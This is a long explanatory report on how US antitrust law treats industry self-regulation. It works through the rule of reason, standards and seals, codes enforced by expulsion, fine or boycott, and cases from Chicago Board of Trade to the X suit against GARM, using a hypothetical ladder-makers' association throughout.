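# Why some industry self-regulation survives antitrust law and some is condemned

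## How antitrust law judges rules that competitors make for themselves

Industry self-regulation means that firms in a trade write rules for their trade and apply them to themselves. Makers of electrical conduit set standards for wiring buildings, film studios run a rating system for their own films, and doctors decide what a hospital must have before they will accredit it. The association, consortium or standards organisation that does this is called a self-regulatory body. Its members are usually rivals, so its rules are subject to antitrust law, the statutes and court decisions that protect competition. A rule that rivals agree to follow nearly always limits how they compete, and lawyers call such a limit a restraint. American courts have upheld many of these restraints and condemned many others.

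Suppose that twelve firms make 90% of the portable ladders sold in the United States, and that they form an association. Its code requires a ladder to hold four times its rated load for one minute, and the members promise not to sell any ladder that fails. The association also has a procedure for members who break the rule, a database of everyone's test results, and a committee that decides who may join and vote. An inspector from the state labour department sits in on its meetings. Its stated purpose is to prevent deaths from ladder falls. A court can find fault with one of these parts of a self-regulatory body and leave the others alone.

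### The statutes and who can use them

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Taken literally, those words would cover most ordinary contracts, because a mill that promises its steel to one buyer cannot sell it to another. Since 1911 the Supreme Court has therefore read them as outlawing only unreasonable restraints. *Antitrust Law* (Cross, 2021), a guide for federal judges, reduces a section 1 case to whether independent firms agreed on something and whether the resulting restraint was unreasonable.

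The Supreme Court describes an agreement as a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". Nobody has to sign anything, and in most courts a firm that joins only because the others pressure it has still agreed. Firms that copy one another, each for its own reasons, have not agreed. Attending a trade meeting is little evidence of an agreement by itself. Debra Valentine, then general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a speech in the late 1990s that guidelines carry little risk when members never agree to follow them.

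An association might also argue that it is a single firm, which cannot conspire with itself. The National Football League made this argument in *American Needle v. NFL* (2010). Its 32 teams had put the licensing of their logos into a jointly owned company, which then gave one manufacturer the exclusive right to make team headgear. The Supreme Court held that section 1 applied, because each team still owned its own trademarks and could have gone back to licensing them separately. Cross recommends a test from the leading treatise on the subject, which is whether one party could have imposed the restraint whatever the others wanted. No ladder maker alone could have made every rival stop selling weak ladders, so the code is an agreement, and incorporating the association would not change that.

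Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids "unfair methods of competition", which include everything section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more. Only the FTC can enforce section 5, usually by ordering the offender to stop. The Supreme Court held in 1999 that the commission has authority over nonprofit associations that bring substantial economic benefits to their for-profit members.

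The FTC shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, which can bring civil or criminal cases, and with state attorneys general and private parties who have lost money. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*, a Supreme Court decision has left the commission as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, though its chair still defends its separate role. Several of these enforcers can challenge the same arrangement at once, as in the litigation over RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026) reports that in the third quarter of 2026 the Justice Department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord in its own case, while a federal court let a group of state attorneys general pursue separate claims against RealPage and three landlords.

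The agreement itself is the offence, so the government need not show that anyone acted on it, but a private plaintiff must show that the agreement caused the plaintiff an actual loss. A plaintiff who does so receives three times the loss, plus legal fees. If the ladder code raised prices by $10 and a hardware chain bought 200,000 ladders from the members, the chain's loss is $2 million and its award is $6 million, which it may collect in full from any one of the twelve makers. A shopper who bought a ladder from the chain generally has no federal damages claim, because the Supreme Court limited those claims to direct buyers in 1977. Courts can also issue injunctions, which may require a self-regulatory body to rewrite or scrap its code. Many government cases end earlier in a consent decree, a court order that settles the case, usually without any admission of a violation. Prison is also possible,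 but prosecutors reserve criminal charges for conduct such as price-fixing and bid rigging.

### Three levels of scrutiny

Judges apply one of three levels of scrutiny to a restraint. Under the per se rule, they condemn a type of agreement without asking what it did or why the parties made it. Price-fixing among competitors is the standard example. Since 1979 the Supreme Court has reserved this rule for practices that appear to be ones that would "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". Courts have treated some group boycotts in much the same way. In 1941 the Supreme Court found it unnecessary to consider the justifications of a guild of dress designers that refused to sell to shops carrying copied designs.

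The rule of reason is at the opposite extreme and is the default. The judge asks whether the restraint harms competition more than it helps, given the facts of the particular trade. The quick look falls between the two and applies to restraints whose harm would be plain to "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics". The plaintiff skips the usual study of the market, and the defendant must justify the restraint at once. In 1984, after considering and rejecting the reasons offered by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), the Supreme Court condemned its cap on the number of college football games on television without requiring proof of market power. Market power is the ability to raise price or cut output profitably without losing customers to others.

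The Court has since limited the quick look. In 1999 it refused to let the FTC use a quick look against a dental association's restrictions on advertising, because it was not obvious whether such restrictions helped or harmed competition. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021) it said that abbreviated review suits only agreements at the extremes. Some obviously threaten to cut output and raise prices. Others are among firms with so little of the market that they could hardly harm competition, and for these a quick look ends in the defendants' favour.

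Courts judge most self-regulation under the rule of reason, which requires a full inquiry. Carrier and Lemley (2025), in *Rule or Reason?*, list trade associations and standard-setting organisations among the arrangements now usually judged this way. This is partly because judges want experience of a practice before they condemn it outright, and partly because the Supreme Court has been slow to apply the per se rule to the rules of professional associations. But self-regulation is not exempt from antitrust law. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), Virginia lawyers whose bar associations had been setting minimum fees argued that a learned profession was not a "trade", and lost. In 1982 the Court also rejected the idea that each new industry deserves a fresh look at whether price-fixing is harmful there.

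So a judge would start by analyzing the ladder code under the rule of reason. If the same twelve firms had agreed on a minimum price of $50 per ladder, the per se rule would apply, and the judge would not consider their evidence that cheap ladders cause deaths.

### The grain traders' rule

The U.S. Supreme Court gave the rule of reason its classic wording in *Chicago Board of Trade v. United States* (1918). The Board was a self-regulatory body with about 1,600 members that ran the world's leading grain market. Members traded in public sessions from 9:30 in the morning until 1:15. A short extra session, the "Call", followed for grain "to arrive", which was on its way to Chicago or not yet shipped. Until 1906, members were free to send country dealers whatever offers they liked after the Call. That year the Board ruled that members could bid for grain to arrive only at the Call's closing price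 from the end of the Call, usually before two o'clock, until the market opened the next morning.

The government sued in 1913. The Board answered that it had adopted the rule to shorten hours and to break the hold of four or five warehousemen on this part of the trade. The trial court struck those explanations from the record and banned the rule.

Justice Louis Brandeis, writing for the Supreme Court, reversed. The government had proved little beyond the rule's existence. It had not tried to show that the rule reduced the grain coming to Chicago, moved prices, or harmed anyone. It argued that the rule was illegal simply because strong traders had agreed on a price for part of the day. Brandeis replied that every agreement about trade restrains somebody, and that the question is whether a restraint "merely regulates and perhaps thereby promotes competition" or instead suppresses it. To decide,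 a court looks at the business before and after the restraint, the restraint's actual or probable effect, and its history and purpose. Brandeis added that purpose matters only as evidence of a restraint's likely consequences, so a good intention does not save a bad rule.

He then judged the Call rule on those terms. It covered a small part of the day's grain, left members free to buy at any price in other cities, and had no appreciable effect on general prices. It also moved bids from private dealings into a public session, brought more dealers into the business, and got country dealers more bids, including some from competing markets. The Court ordered the case dismissed.

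The government's argument was stronger than the result suggests. For more than nineteen hours a day, the Call rule did fix the price at which rivals could bid. The government's lawyers compared it to an agreement among meat packers not to bid against one another for cattle, which the Court had struck down. A plaintiff today would call the Call rule price-fixing and ask for the per se rule. It survived because Brandeis saw it as a narrow rule about trading hours that brought more buyers to the sellers.

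His list of relevant facts covered what judges should consider but not in what order, a weakness that later judges spent decades fixing. Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who became a federal judge, complained in 1984 that when everything is relevant, nothing is dispositive.

### The ladder code, step by step

Courts have since turned the inquiry into a series of steps, with the burden of producing evidence shifting between plaintiff and defendant. Carrier (2019), in *The Four-Step Rule of Reason*, lists the steps as harm, justification, alternative and balancing. Suppose the hardware chain sues the ladder makers. Before the code, members sold 10 million ladders a year at $40 each. Now they sell 9 million a year, all tested, at $50 each.

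*Harm.* The chain must prove that the code substantially harmed competition, not just that the chain lost a cheap product. It can show directly that the code raised prices, cut output or lowered quality. Or it can show market power, which means defining the market (including whether stepstools and scaffolds belong in it), measuring the members' share, and showing that outsiders cannot fill the gap. Failing to show the last point could defeat the case even against firms with nine-tenths of sales, because the code can't keep prices up if an importer can bring in $40 ladders next month. The makers will also argue that a $50 ladder that holds is a different product from a $40 ladder that might fail, so the price of a given quality never rose. If the chain doesn't persuade the judge that competition suffered, the makers win without having to justify the code.

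*Justification.* If the chain succeeds, the makers must offer a procompetitive justification, a reason for the restraint that counts because it improves competition. They should say that buyers cannot see whether a rung will hold, that good manufacturers used to have no credible way to prove that theirs would, and that the test lets buyers choose ladders on strength as well as price. Saying that the test makes ladders safer does not quite qualify. Carrier and Lemley state the rule that a government, but not private firms, may decide that some other value matters more than competition. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the engineering profession's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The justification must also fit the facts. An association of truck-leasing companies once defended a restraint on the ground that members would otherwise exploit one another's emergency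 repair service for free. It lost because members were already charging each other for repairs. The ladder makers' justification would fail in the same way if every ladder already carried a reliable strength rating.

*Alternative.* The chain may now show that the makers could get the same benefit through a less restrictive alternative, meaning one that limits competition less. The obvious one here is to test every ladder, print the result on a label, and leave the weak ones on sale. Courts have not settled how much less restrictive an alternative must be. In *Alston* the Supreme Court said that firms need not use anything like the least restrictive means, and then upheld a ruling against the NCAA because its limits on education-related benefits for athletes were far stricter than necessary. Carrier and Lemley find this part of the opinion close to incomprehensible. The Ninth Circuit, the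 federal appeals court for the western states, requires an alternative to be substantially less restrictive and virtually as effective, without costing significantly more. In a case about a hospital's training requirements for doctors who perform caesarean sections, the plaintiff proposed collecting more information from each doctor instead. The court rejected that alternative because it would have cost too much. It then went on to the last step, balancing, and upheld the requirements because the benefit of keeping up the quality of care offset any harm to competition.

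The makers' best argument against using a label instead of a ban is that the person on the ladder is often not the person who bought it. A roofer never sees the label on the ladder that his employer bought. That is a good argument for banning weak ladders, but it concerns safety, and the court is supposed to count only benefits to competition.

*Balancing.* If no alternative will do, the judge or jury weighs harm against benefit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the code raises the price of a ladder from $40 to $50. Nine million buyers care about strength, and proof of it is worth $15 to each, so each comes out $5 ahead, for a total gain of $45 million. Another million buyers don't care about proof. If a ladder is worth $48 to each of them, they won't pay $50, and each loses the $8 benefit of buying at the old price, for a total loss of $8 million. The code produces a net gain of $37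 million. If proof were worth $9 instead of $15, the code would produce a net loss of $17 million. In the first case, the label would have been better than the code, because it would have kept the whole $45 million gain without harming the indifferent buyers. This is why courts ask about alternatives before they weigh harm against benefit.

Judges seldom get figures like these. Robert Bork, when he was a federal appeals judge, thought courts usually could not weigh harm against benefit. Courts also disagree on whether this weighing is still part of the test. The Supreme Court's two latest descriptions of the rule of reason, in 2018 and 2021, end at the third step, which asks whether a less restrictive rule would bring the same benefit. Carrier and Lemley argue that neither case depended on the point and that the omission may have been an accident, but three federal appeals courts now leave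 the weighing out. The Ninth Circuit kept it in *Epic Games v. Apple* (2023), though only as a brief check on the result already reached. In a court that stops at three steps, the ladder makers would win if their code had a proven benefit and no good substitute, however much harm it did.

### How often each step decides

Very few cases get as far as this dispute. Michael Carrier, a law professor at Rutgers, collected all 495 rule-of-reason decisions from 1977 to 1999 and found that courts dismissed 84% at the first step because the plaintiff had not shown a significant harm to competition. In 3%, the defendant failed to justify its conduct. At most 1% were decided on whether a less restrictive alternative existed, and in 4% courts reached balancing, where they weigh harm against benefit. His update, *The Rule of Reason* (Carrier 2009), covers 222 final decisions from the following decade.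 Of these, 215 ended at the first step, five reached balancing, and defendants won 221. In a further count up to February 2021, one case in 180 reached balancing. Across the three counts, courts balanced in 26 of 897 cases (about 3%) and ended 809 (90%) at the first step.

The counts cover every industry and type of restraint, so they do not measure how often self-regulation survives antitrust challenges. They also omit some of the plaintiffs' better cases, because Carrier included only final rulings by judges. Suits that survived a motion to dismiss and then settled are missing, as are unreported jury verdicts. Carrier doubts that the missing verdicts change much. The missing settlements may matter more, since a defendant who has just lost a motion and faces triple damages has good reason to settle.

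Even so, four of the seven cases from 1999 to 2009 that got past the first step concerned the rules of an association: the dental association's advertising limits, after that case returned to a lower court; a code of ethics for estate agents; a rule of the governing body for equestrian sport; and a rule under which Visa and MasterCard, then networks of member banks, forbade their members to issue American Express or Discover cards. The associations won the first three. The plaintiff won the card case, the only plaintiff's victory of the decade, and the card rule was the only one of the four that shut out named rivals. Four cases are too few to prove anything, but it seems likely that harm from a formal rule, written down and openly enforced, is easier to prove than harm from most business conduct.

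Given these numbers, the parties often fight over which level of scrutiny applies, a question of law for the judge. Under the per se rule, the defendant cannot justify the agreement and usually loses once the plaintiff proves it exists. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff usually loses before the defendant has to offer a justification. The plaintiff therefore describes the ladder code as an agreement to take a product off the market, while the makers describe it as a product standard. The judge's choice between these descriptions often decides the case.

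### What counts as surviving

This report uses two terms to compare cases. A rule *survived* if a court upheld it or dismissed the challenge to it, or if an agency cleared it, for instance in a business review letter, in which the Justice Department states whether it intends to challenge a firm's proposed conduct. A rule was *condemned* if a judgment went against it or if the body behind it accepted a consent decree.

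These outcomes differ in how much they prove. A judge who rules on the pleadings has seen no evidence and takes the plaintiff's alleged facts as true. A dismissal at this stage shows only that the complaint did not describe a violation, so the rule may still do harm. A refusal to dismiss proves even less and does not count as condemnation. A business review letter states the department's present intentions and does not prevent a state or a customer from suing.

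Consent decrees are better evidence of what enforcers object to than of what the law forbids, because a defendant can have good reasons to sign one over a rule that it could have defended. Litigation is expensive, and if the government wins in court, private plaintiffs can use the victory as initial proof in their own suits for triple damages. They cannot do that with a decree that the defendant signed before any testimony. The computer maker Dell, for example, told a standards group that it knew of no relevant patents, then asserted one against the group's standard. It settled with the FTC in 1996. One commissioner dissented, and no court reviewed the commission's theory.

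### From suspicion to conditional approval

According to Valentine, the FTC and the Justice Department moved from "instinctive aggression to watchful encouragement" in their treatment of industry self-regulation. Early enforcers tended to see a trade association as a standing conspiracy of its members. Valentine did not think this foolish, because around 1900 rivals had few reasons to cooperate other than to raise prices, and industrial standards were rare. Later, products had to work together, and buyers needed help judging goods they could not assess for themselves. Enforcers also accepted that they lacked the staff and expertise to manage every market in detail.

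According to Valentine, however, the government steps in when members use a self-regulatory body to run a cartel, to weaken an important kind of competition, or to exclude or punish a firm that threatens them. The ladder association shows all the warning signs she drew from Supreme Court cases: its members share one economic interest, its rules are mandatory in practice, and its members together dominate the market.

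In guidelines issued in 2000, the antitrust agencies promised not to challenge a collaboration whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market, with exceptions for plainly harmful agreements. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), were working on an update by July 2026. For now, firms that want to write a common code have less official guidance than they had ten years ago. In September 2026, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior American official said that enforcers needed to hear more about possible collaborations on AI safety before deciding whether these were a problem.

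## What happens to a firm that disobeys

Suppose one of the twelve ladder makers keeps selling a $40 ladder that fails the strength test. The association could repeat its advice against weak ladders. It could publish the maker's name, refuse to put its seal on the ladder, expel the maker, or fine it. It could also tell hardware chains to stop stocking the ladder, and have the other eleven makers stop supplying any chain that refused. The legal risk rises along this list because buyers have less and less choice. Shoppers can still buy the ladder after reading a warning, unless their local stores have all dropped it.

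### Advice that nobody has to follow

Easterbrook, by then a judge, opened his opinion in the Seventh Circuit's *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989) by writing that "there can be no restraint of trade without a restraint". Eight eye surgeons had sued the Academy, the largest association in their profession, over radial keratotomy, an operation that corrects nearsightedness by making shallow cuts in the cornea. American doctors had begun performing it in 1978. In 1980 a federal advisory council called it experimental, and the Academy endorsed the label in a press release that urged caution until researchers knew more. The surgeons claimed that this was a conspiracy to restrain their trade.

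A jury found for the Academy after a month of trial. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that the case should never have gone to trial. The Academy had not told its members to stop operating, disciplined anyone who did, or persuaded hospitals or insurers to refuse. One plaintiff performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 in 1983. Easterbrook reasoned that the restraints are the devices an association uses to enforce its views, and that without them each firm is making its own decisions. He said the remedy for a mistaken label was more speech. The Academy president's wish to stop the operation's "proliferation" made no difference, because hostility is legal unless it harms competition.

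The surgeons had conceded most of the points that might have helped them, including that the Academy did not coordinate with hospitals or insurers. But the principle is broad, and it protected the Academy's statement whether or not the statement was correct.

An association may also want to name the firms that ignore its guidelines. In *Self Regulation and Antitrust*, a speech he gave as FTC chairman, Pitofsky (1998) argued that this does not turn advice into coercion if the association follows a fair procedure. Buyers get accurate information that they might not be able to gather themselves, and the pressure on the firm comes from its own informed customers. Valentine took the same view. In *Prepared Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2000), testimony to the Senate about violent entertainment, the FTC suggested that film, music and video-game companies might publish a "Hall of Shame"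 of shops that broke a promise not to sell certain products to children. These are enforcers' opinions and do not bind a court, though they go no further than *Schachar* does.

The advertising industry combines publicity with the threat of a government case. Since 1971 its National Advertising Division has investigated complaints from consumers and rival advertisers about misleading advertisements. An advertiser that disagrees with the result can appeal to a review board that includes people from outside the industry. Advertisers don't have to comply, but the decisions are public, and if an advertiser refuses, its case often goes to the FTC, which does its own investigation. Pitofsky reported that the system had handled more than 3,500 cases by 1998 and that in the clear majority the advertiser dropped or changed the advertisement.

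The only penalty the industry itself imposes in this system is publicity. The referral is a threat only because deceptive advertising is already illegal. The ladder association could report a maker that lied about its ladder's strength, but it would have nothing to report if the maker sold a weak ladder and said so on the label.

### A withheld seal

The Fifth Circuit's *Consolidated Metal Products Inc v. American Petroleum Institute* (1988) concerned sucker rods, the steel rods that connect a pump in an oil well to the machinery at the surface. The American Petroleum Institute (API), the oil industry's trade association, was the only domestic body that set standards for oil field equipment, and it licensed its monogram to products that met them. Consolidated had designed a cheaper rod with screw-on ends instead of ends forged as one piece with the rod. It sold nearly 12 million feet of these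 rods in 1981 without the monogram, and applied for approval that June. A subcommittee of rod buyers doubted that the rods met the specification, which had hardly changed since 1927. API licensed the monogram in April 1983, almost two years after the application, and Consolidated sued a week later.

The Fifth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held that denying a valuable certificate without justification is not enough by itself to violate section 1. No buyer had agreed to use only approved rods, and nobody had forced one to, so Consolidated remained free to sell. The judges compared the monogram to a favourable review in the magazine *Consumer Reports*. They reasoned that buyers rely on it because API has judged products well, and that if API starts judging badly, some will try unapproved rods and discover the mistake. The court also feared that a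 trial over every refusal would turn federal judges into "boards of automatic review" for standards committees, and that the threat of triple damages would discourage people from writing useful standards.

The argument that buyers will correct a seal program's mistakes is stronger for sucker rods than for ladders. An oil company can put unapproved rods in a well and see whether they break. A shopper can't learn from using one ladder whether one in ten thousand collapses, so a good ladder that was wrongly refused a seal could stay unpopular for years. The court admitted that the danger to competition was greatest in the short run, before enough buyers had shopped around, but thought that warranties, free samples and outside tests would reduce it.

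Consolidated's case was also unusually weak because, by the time of the appeal, it no longer alleged that rival rod makers had conspired with API. In 1982 the Supreme Court had ruled against a standards body, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose staff had conspired with the plaintiff's competitors and whose codes had the force of law. The Fifth Circuit distinguished that case on both points. It also declined to follow Lawrence Sullivan, who wrote an antitrust treatise and thought that even a purely advisory standard should be illegal per se if it was unreasonable.

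Sullivan drew his rule from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light and Coke Company* (1961). Radiant made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. It twice submitted the burner for the American Gas Association's seal of approval, which covered safety, usefulness and durability, but did not get it. Radiant alleged that the tests were not objective, that its competitors influenced them, and that its burner was safer and more efficient than burners that had passed. The complaint resembled Consolidated's, except that Radiant also alleged that the gas utilities in the association refused to supply gas for any burner without the seal.

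The lower courts dismissed Radiant's suit because the complaint did not show harm to the public at large. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. Customers will not buy a burner, however good, if no utility will sell gas for it, so the Court held that the alleged refusal was itself a kind of harm that the Sherman Act forbids. The ruling only let Radiant go ahead with its suit. No one had yet given evidence on whether the utilities had refused, whether the tests were biased, or whether the unapproved burner was dangerous. The Court objected to the refusal to sell gas and did not hold that the association had to give Radiant the seal.

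The gas association's seal and API's monogram were much alike, but other firms used them differently. Advice can become binding without any change in its wording. Members may promise one another to follow it, or suppliers or customers may promise to turn away anyone who ignores it, as the utilities allegedly did. The standard may also become so important that nobody can sell without it. In *Allied Tube* (1988), a case about plastic electrical conduit, the private code that left the product out was voluntary on paper, but many governments had copied it into law. Even without those laws, according to Valentine, builders would not have used conduit that the code didn't approve, and insurers would not have covered the buildings.

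### Rules that members must obey

The Direct Marketing Association, a trade group for firms that sell by mail and telephone, kept lists of people who did not want to hear from its members. Members did not have to follow the lists. In the late 1990s the association asked the FTC's staff whether it could require them to do so, and also to tell customers about any sale of their names to other firms and stop selling the name of any customer who objected.

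The staff recognised that rivals would be agreeing not to solicit certain customers, which directly limits competition. They saw no antitrust problem because the limit applied only to people who had asked for it. No consumer would lose information they wanted, and consumers would gain a choice they were unlikely to get unless the industry or the government acted. Valentine added that people who liked the policy would be more likely to buy from the members.

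This opinion doesn't help the ladder makers much, because everyone on a no-call list chose to be there. Shoppers don't get to choose whether weak ladders are taken off the shelf, even if they want a cheap one for changing light bulbs.

A compulsory rule also needs a penalty for members who break it. The film, music and video-game industries rated their own products, but in the FTC's undercover surveys unaccompanied children aged 13 to 16 were able to buy games rated for adults and recordings with warning labels 85% of the time, and just over half the cinemas let them into restricted films. In 2000 the commission urged the three industries to write codes against marketing such products to children and to punish members who ignored them. It testified to senators that expelling a member was generally unlikely to restrain competition much unless the member needed the association to compete. Few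 entertainment companies needed their association to compete.

In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to apply the per se rule to a buying cooperative's expulsion of a member without some showing that the cooperative had market power or controlled something rivals needed. For a ladder maker, the question would be what it loses by being expelled. If it loses only its seat at meetings, expulsion is a weak penalty and carries little legal risk. If hardware chains buy only from members, expulsion has much the same effect as a boycott.

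The commission was more hesitant about action against retailers. It thought that producers could probably discipline a retailer that broke its promise not to sell their violent products to children. The risk would come if producers tried to stop the retailer from dealing with a manufacturer outside the association, because they would then be using the retailer to act against a competitor.

### The dress designers' guild

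The Fashion Originators' Guild of America put pressure on competitors through dress shops, and it used nearly every other penalty too. Its members made expensive dresses and objected to manufacturers selling cheaper copies, a practice they called "style piracy". They admitted that neither patent nor copyright protected their designs. In 1936, the guild's 176 dress makers sold more than 38% of the women's garments that wholesaled at $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941). Most dress shops had to carry some of these makers' products.

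The guild registered its members' designs and sent "shoppers" into stores to look for copies. Tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, subject to appeal. The guild sent its members red cards naming the shops that would not cooperate, and members refused to sell to those shops. It audited members' books to find forbidden sales. It fined one offender $1,500 and warned that the next fine would be $5,000. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because they feared losing their supplies. Affiliated textile firms sold cloth only to dress makers who sold only to cooperating shops.

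When the FTC ordered the guild to stop, the guild pointed out that the commission had not found higher prices, lower output or worse dresses. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that the antitrust laws cover more than those harms, and that the guild aimed to destroy a rival kind of manufacture. It upheld the commission's refusal to hear much of the guild's evidence that piracy hurt workers, shops and consumers. The Court held that even if every state treated copying as a legal wrong, competitors would not have been entitled to combine to suppress it.

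It is hard to tell which part of the scheme would have been enough to make it illegal. The guild had a commanding share of the market, coerced thousands of shops that did not want to take part, and attacked a whole class of rivals. It also limited its members' discounts and helped decide which days shops could hold special sales, neither of which had much to do with copying. The case would have been different for an association that only fined its own members for selling copies.

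A programme that the FTC helped to develop in 1997 shares some of the guild's features. Firms that compiled and sold personal data, such as unlisted telephone numbers and social security numbers, agreed on principles for handling it. An outside reviewer was to check each firm every year. Valentine reported that the signatories also promised not to sell to any firm whose conduct was inconsistent with the principles. She expected this ban to be highly effective because the signatories included the three big credit bureaus, which collected the vast majority of such data in the United States.

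The arrangement was a collective refusal to deal by firms that controlled the supply of data. Its defenders could argue that it kept sensitive data from people who would misuse it, and that the guild had no comparable interest to protect. But the FTC's support would not have prevented a data seller that lost its supply from suing.

### How much punishment the law allows

Pitofsky thought that lawyers read too much into the older cases. He argued that purely voluntary rules may fail to protect consumers, so an association can legitimately want penalties. He would judge a penalty by whether it shuts a firm out in a way that matters to competition. Firms that sue over a denied certificate almost always lose, especially if they can still sell without it. Some agreements limit only competition that the law does not aim to protect. He imagined beer companies agreeing not to advertise on college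 campuses, where much of the audience is too young to buy beer. Legal sales would hardly suffer, since the companies would have plenty of other ways to reach adults.

The Supreme Court has used stricter language. In the guild case, Justice Hugo Black objected to an "extra-governmental agency" with its own tribunals for punishing violations, which he thought intruded on the power of Congress. Pitofsky expected courts to still condemn the guild but doubted that Black's words should apply as strongly to other associations. In *Allied Tube*, the Court said that joint efforts to enforce a standard face "more rigorous antitrust scrutiny" than mere agreement on one. Pitofsky quoted this line and answered that it did not require associations to give up enforcement. He was right, because courts can scrutinize enforcement more strictly without banning it, and most of these cases remain under the rule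 of reason.

The outcomes give his argument less support than he claimed. In *Schachar* and *Consolidated Metal* the associations won, but neither had punished anybody, and the plaintiffs kept selling in large numbers. Associations whose measures did cut a rival off from customers have done badly in court. A year after *Schachar*, the same court, the Seventh Circuit, affirmed in *Wilk v. American Medical Association* that the doctors' association was liable for its boycott of chiropractors. A penalty is legally safest when the firm can ignore it, but such a penalty may not change what the firm does. This problem is worst when the association punishes a rival. An association has more freedom to discipline a member for breaking a rule the member accepted, if the member can leave and stay in business.

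Pitofsky also put great weight on procedure. He said courts had found liability in standard-setting cases only where there were serious abuses of process. One of his examples was *Radiant Burners*, but in that case the Supreme Court had only revived a complaint, without finding liability. The dress guild was not a standard-setting body, but its registration, hearings and appeals did not help it. The Fifth Circuit treated API's lack of any appeal as irrelevant. A fair hearing may persuade a judge that an association's stated purpose is sincere, but it can't make a boycott of competitors lawful.

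An association also cannot defend itself by showing that the conduct it punished was illegal. The Supreme Court said so in 1986, in a case against a group of Indiana dentists. Pitofsky accepted this because competitors may misread a statute or enforce it too zealously. The advertising industry avoids the problem by leaving final enforcement to the FTC.

### Advertisers and X

The Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) is harder to classify. The World Federation of Advertisers, which estimates that its members account for about 90% of the world's marketing spending, set it up in 2019 to keep brands' advertisements away from harmful online material. GARM published common definitions of such material, including hate speech and terrorism, and listed some content as unfit for any advertising. Its members included advertisers, the agencies that buy space for them, and some of the platforms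 that sell it.

X, formerly Twitter, sued the federation and several advertisers in August 2024. It alleged that after Elon Musk bought the company in 2022, GARM's members had agreed to withhold advertising to make it follow GARM's standards. The federation denied any wrongdoing but closed GARM within days, before any judge had ruled on the case, saying that the litigation had drained its resources.

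GARM did no more than the eye doctors' academy if each advertiser read the definitions and then made up its own mind about X. But if the advertisers promised one another to leave, or to stay away until X complied, they made the kind of agreement that was missing in *Schachar*. The Fifth Circuit accepted API's monogram because buyers still judged for themselves, and advertisers bound by such a promise would not have been doing so. Many advertisers left in the same few weeks, but that doesn't settle whether they had an agreement, because they were all reacting to the same news about the company.

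Even an agreed withdrawal would differ from the guild's boycott, because the dress makers were trying to destroy their competitors, while most of the advertisers were X's customers. Customers who act together can still harm competition, for example by forcing a seller's prices below the competitive level or by weakening one platform to the benefit of another, but X would have to show such harm. The Fifth Circuit wrote in *Consolidated Metal* that others' refusal to buy a plaintiff's products does not by itself give the plaintiff a claim under the rule of reason.

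The advertisers had a business reason for caution, since few brands want to appear beside racist posts. X's best reply is that each brand could have protected itself without asking what the others were doing. Common definitions make that easier because an advertiser can tell a platform what it wants in terms both understand. An agreement on which platforms to avoid adds nothing to that protection, and it would be the hardest part of such a scheme to defend.

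The FTC made a similar distinction in 2025, when it let the advertising group Omnicom buy its rival Interpublic on condition that the merged company not steer clients' money away from media outlets because of their politics. Omnicom could still follow an individual client's instructions. It accepted these terms to complete the merger, so no court decided whether an agreement among agencies to avoid such outlets would have violated the Sherman Act.

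## What the rule does to price, output and innovation

When enforcement makes members obey a rule, the cost to buyers depends on what the rule requires. If each of the twelve ladder makers promises to make no more than 750,000 ladders a year, buyers will predictably pay more because ladders will be scarcer. Lawyers call that an output restriction, an agreement among competitors to make, sell or develop less than they otherwise would. It raises prices as a minimum price would, and courts normally apply the per se rule to it too.

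Most self-regulatory bodies write rules about things other than price, such as how good a product must be, what a seller may claim about it, or when a new model may appear. These rules can also raise prices, but indirectly, and a court usually wants to be shown how.

### Every standard keeps something off the market

The ladder code has to exclude some ladders, because a strength test that every ladder passed would be useless. The Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube* that agreeing on a product standard is "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products", a line Pitofsky quoted in describing the dangers of self-regulation. But if exclusion alone were illegal, so would be every one of the roughly 32,000 private standards that James Miller, who chaired the FTC in the early 1980s, counted in the United States. Miller (1985) wrote in *The FTC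 and Voluntary Standards* that excluding a product may be well justified in the vast majority of cases, and that antitrust analysis looks at the reason for the exclusion and how far it goes.

One way to find the reason for the rule is to ask how the members profit from it. The ladder makers may profit because buyers trust a tested ladder and will pay more for it. They would then want the test even if importers kept selling weak ladders. Or they may profit only because the $40 ladder is gone and its buyers have to spend $50. In that case, the test is worth nothing to them if buyers can still get cheap ladders elsewhere. Members seldom admit to the second motive, so judges look for it in the details of the rule, especially in exemptions that don't fit the stated purpose.

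A sincere reason for a rule does not settle whether it is lawful. In *Self Regulation and The Interface Between Consumer Protection and Antitrust*, a talk he gave as an FTC commissioner, Leary (2004) imagined a trade group that believes, on objective grounds, that organic produce is healthier and requires its members to meet organic standards. Many shoppers don't care whether produce is organic, so the group has substituted its judgement for theirs. Leary would therefore ask whether a seller of ordinary vegetables could still make a living. He would not ask that about a rule against fraudulent weight-loss advertisements, because no shopper wants to be cheated.

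### Two products in one commercial

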